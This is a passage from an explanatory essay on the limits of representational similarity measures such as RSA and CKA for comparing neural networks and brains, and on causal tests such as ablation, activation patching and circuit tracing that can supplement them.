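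To measure the organisation of units, the researchers treated each unit, rather than each stimulus, as a point. A unit's coordinates are its responses to the stimuli, so units that respond alike lie close together. The researchers then used a score called Gromov–Wasserstein similarity to measure how well the shape of one network's cloud of units could be fitted to another's. The table gives averages over 20 training runs. Its first three rows compare networks with the ordinary ones.

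| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of unit organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap between digits in the units that matter | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The extra objective was designed to change how units are organised, so the fall in the third row is partly a result of that design. The last two rows are better evidence that the change had consequences. The fourth comes from attribution, which uses the network's gradients to estimate how much each unit contributes to an answer. In the networks with specialist units, different digits depended on less overlapping sets of units. Units that preferred the same digit were also more strongly connected to each other, especially in the second convolutional layer.

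The experiment shows that an RSA score of 0.96 is compatible with a substantial difference in how units are organised, so an interpretability researcher who finds a group of "seven" units in one network can't assume that the other has one. Bertram and colleagues go further and conclude that the two kinds of network have fundamentally different internal architectures. That is too strong for some of these results, since the differences in overlap and in robustness to blur are small. Attribution is also an estimate, and silencing the units would be a more direct test.

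### Same layer, different training updates

Even identical activations don't determine how a network will change with further training. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proved this for the last set of weights, which turns a layer's activations into answers. If a is the activation pattern for an input and e lists the error at each output, the update to these weights depends on every product of an entry in a with an entry in e. The inner product of the updates for two tasks is then

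g · g′ = (a · a′)(e · e′)

Suppose two tasks use the same photographs and the same layer, but one is to classify the animal as a cat or a dog and the other is to classify it as indoors or outdoors. For one photograph, the errors on the four outputs (cat, dog, indoors, outdoors) could be (−0.3, 0.3, 0, 0) in the first task and (0, 0, 0.4, −0.4) in the second. Their inner product is 0, so the updates are orthogonal whatever the activations are. But the RDMs are identical because they come from the same layer and photographs, so RSA gives a score of 1.

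The result is almost obvious in this example, because the two tasks adjust different weights. It also concerns how networks learn rather than how they produce their current answers, and the two systems here share the same mechanism up to the last step. But people do use similarity scores to guess whether training on one task will help with another. In one of Sweeney's tests on a language model, the prompts were the same and only the required answer word varied. Measures based on activations alone picked the best source of training data 20% of the time, which was chance, while a measure that included the errors picked it 66.7% of the time.

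### Why hard tasks might lead to shared mechanisms

These examples show that systems with similar RDMs can work differently, but they don't show how often trained networks and brains with similar RDMs do. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that a hard task, unlike an easy one, can be solved in only a few ways, so two systems that both solve it should resemble each other. They prove versions of this idea for networks with no unnecessary units.

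One of their theorems starts with two networks whose corresponding layers can be converted into each other by a linear map, like the one fitted in regression. This is normally a weak match because the map can mix the units freely. But the nonlinear function in each unit limits the mixing. A unit that replaces negative sums with zero has a kink in its output where its input crosses zero. If two networks mixed the same information differently before applying this function, their kinks would fall in different places, and no linear map could make the next layers match. So if two adjacent layers both match, the units that the task depends on must match one by one, apart from their scale.

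The theorem gives a lower limit on the share of matched units:

share of matched units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of units that any network of the same general design would need in that layer to solve the task. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs 80, at least 80% of the units must match. If the layer has 4,096 units and the task needs 400, the theorem guarantees a match for less than 10% of them. The theorem is therefore informative only for networks not much larger than the task requires.

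A second theorem shows that a match at the last layer forces matches in earlier ones, provided the layers are minimal and the weights don't have certain rare values. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similarities between networks and brains are probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks. They leave open whether brains and trained networks are minimal, and whether learning avoids those rare weight values. Large networks often aren't minimal. For example, when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some layers from wide and deep ResNets, the networks lost little accuracy.

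The theory also explains how two networks that share a mechanism could get a low RSA score. Suppose a layer in one network has one unit for shape and one for colour, and a layer in another has 25 copies of the shape unit and one colour unit. Regression would find a perfect match, because the extra copies don't affect the fit. But the copies multiply the contribution of shape to the squared distances by 25, so the RDMs could look very different. Yamins and Nayebi show that an RDM can be divided into a core that reflects the task and a remainder that comes from such irrelevant differences. The core follows the same rules as the units. Yamins and Nayebi also describe ways to remove the remainder before comparing RDMs.

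Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts that among networks that perform well, regression should agree with behaviour better than RSA does. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, which Yamins and Nayebi attribute to the untrained and poorly performing networks in that study. This is plausible, but testing it would require repeating the comparison with only networks that perform well.

The counterexamples described above don't refute the theory, because it allows many solutions to easy tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits or reading a class from one pixel. Under the theory, a high RSA score shows a shared mechanism only if the task is hard, the networks are minimal and the match is nearly perfect, and most scores between networks and brains are far from perfect.

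### Did RSA ever claim to find mechanisms?

Another defence is that critics blame RSA for a claim its developers never made. According to Dujmović and colleagues, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen acknowledge that the same geometry can arise from different activity in individual neurons, and see this as an advantage because a later brain area can often read out the same information however the neurons divide it up. Some philosophers go further and hold that a representation gets its meaning entirely from its relations to other representations. On that view, two systems with the same RDM represent the stimuli in the same way by definition.

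This defence works against the objection from Bertram and colleagues, since RSA was designed to disregard how units divide information. It works less well against the problem of confounded stimuli, because a researcher who wants to know whether the brain uses shape or texture is asking about more than the relations between representations. Even someone who accepts the philosophical view has to explain why the gloss and roundness systems are identical for four objects and opposed for another four.

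Researchers have also drawn conclusions that go beyond geometry. Dujmović and colleagues cite the 2016 study of objects by Cichy and colleagues, which took the match between RDMs as evidence about why visual hierarchies emerge in the brain. Dujmović and colleagues still recommend RSA for testing hypothesis RDMs, where the analyst knows what feature each RDM is based on. They also ask researchers to write "similar representational geometry" instead of "similar representations".

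### What interpretability researchers need to add

The easiest addition is a set of stimuli that separates the competing features. If shape and texture are correlated in ordinary photographs, the analyst can use pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Dujmović and colleagues also recommend Tal Golan and colleagues' method of searching for controversial stimuli, which are pictures on which two models make conflicting predictions. Natural photographs have too many features to separate them all, so this approach works best when the analyst has a short list of competing features.

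Stimuli can show which features a system responds to, but not which of its parts contribute to its performance. Silencing a part (ablation) can test this, but the analyst needs a control, such as silencing a random group of equally active units, because any large disturbance can lower accuracy. Ablation can also miss an important part if another part compensates for its loss.

Replacing activations is a more specific test. The analyst runs a network on two inputs, copies part of the activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to match the copied activity. To transfer activity between two networks, the analyst must first fit a map from one layer to the other, as Sexton and Love did between brain recordings and VGG-16. If the second network still gives the right answers, its later layers can use the transferred activity, but the two networks may have computed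 that activity differently.

Circuit tracing follows the effect of particular units or features from layer to layer to the answer. In language models, researchers often trace these paths through a substitute model whose features are easier to interpret, so they need to confirm the result by intervening on the original model. Bertram and colleagues point out that RSA and CKA cannot detect these paths. They propose their measure of unit organisation as a faster complement to circuit tracing, but don't claim that it identifies causal circuits.

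Interventions on brains are rarer. Grujičić and Illari's *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics* discusses a 2019 experiment in which Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used pictures to control neurons in macaque V4. The researchers fitted a linear map from a network's units to the recorded neural sites, then used the network's predictions to generate artificial pictures. Some were meant to drive a site beyond its usual maximum, and others to activate one site while keeping the rest quiet.

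The pictures did shift V4 activity in the desired direction. This is stronger evidence than a correlation on existing photographs, because it tests the network's predictions on pictures unlike those used to fit it. But Grujičić and Illari conclude that the network improves prediction and control without yet explaining object recognition. Knowing which picture excites a group of neurons doesn't show what those neurons contribute when a monkey recognizes a chair.

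### From a score to a causal test

The pixel experiment can show how these methods fit together. Suppose an analyst receives the normal network and a pixel network without knowing how they were trained. On photographs with the added pixel, both are accurate and their RSA score is close to the noise ceiling. The analyst suspects that one relies on the pixel and tests both on a photograph of a dog.

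| Test | Normal network | Pixel network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog with the dog pixel | Dog | Dog |
| Dog without a pixel | Dog | Close to guessing |
| Dog with the ship pixel | Dog | Ship |
| Dog with the dog pixel, but with pixel activity copied from the ship version | Dog | Ship |
| Dog with the dog pixel, but with pixel activity silenced | Dog | Close to guessing |

The first two rows summarize what Dujmović and colleagues found across many photographs. The others are predictions from their account of the two networks. Removing the pixel already shows that the networks depend on different features, but a network might fail without it simply because the picture looks unfamiliar. The ship pixel helps rule out that explanation, because a network that labels a picture of a dog "ship" must be using the pixel's position.

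For the last two tests, the analyst runs the network on the same dog photograph with each of the two pixels. In an early convolutional layer, the activity differs only around the two pixel positions. Copying that activity from the ship version into the dog version should change the pixel network's answer. This is much like editing the picture, but the analyst can repeat the test at deeper layers, where the pixel's effect has spread. Copying one feature map at a time there would show which maps carry the signal. Repeating this from layer to layer traces the circuit from the pixel to the answer.

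Transferring activity between the two networks would be less informative here. The pixel network's last convolutional layer separates all ten classes when the pixel is present. A map fitted on those photographs could probably translate its activity well enough for the normal network's final layers to classify new photographs with the pixel correctly. The test would then suggest a shared mechanism for the same reason as RSA did, and would fail only once the analyst removed the pixel. The analyst therefore still needs stimuli that separate the features, even when using an intervention.

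When a human brain takes the place of the normal network, only the tests that change the picture are practical, but they can still be decisive. If the suspected confound is texture, the analyst can record responses to pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, then compute new RDMs for the brain and the network. Two cat-shaped pictures with different textures should have a low dissimilarity in the brain's RDM if the brain relies on shape, and a high dissimilarity in the network's RDM if the network relies on texture.
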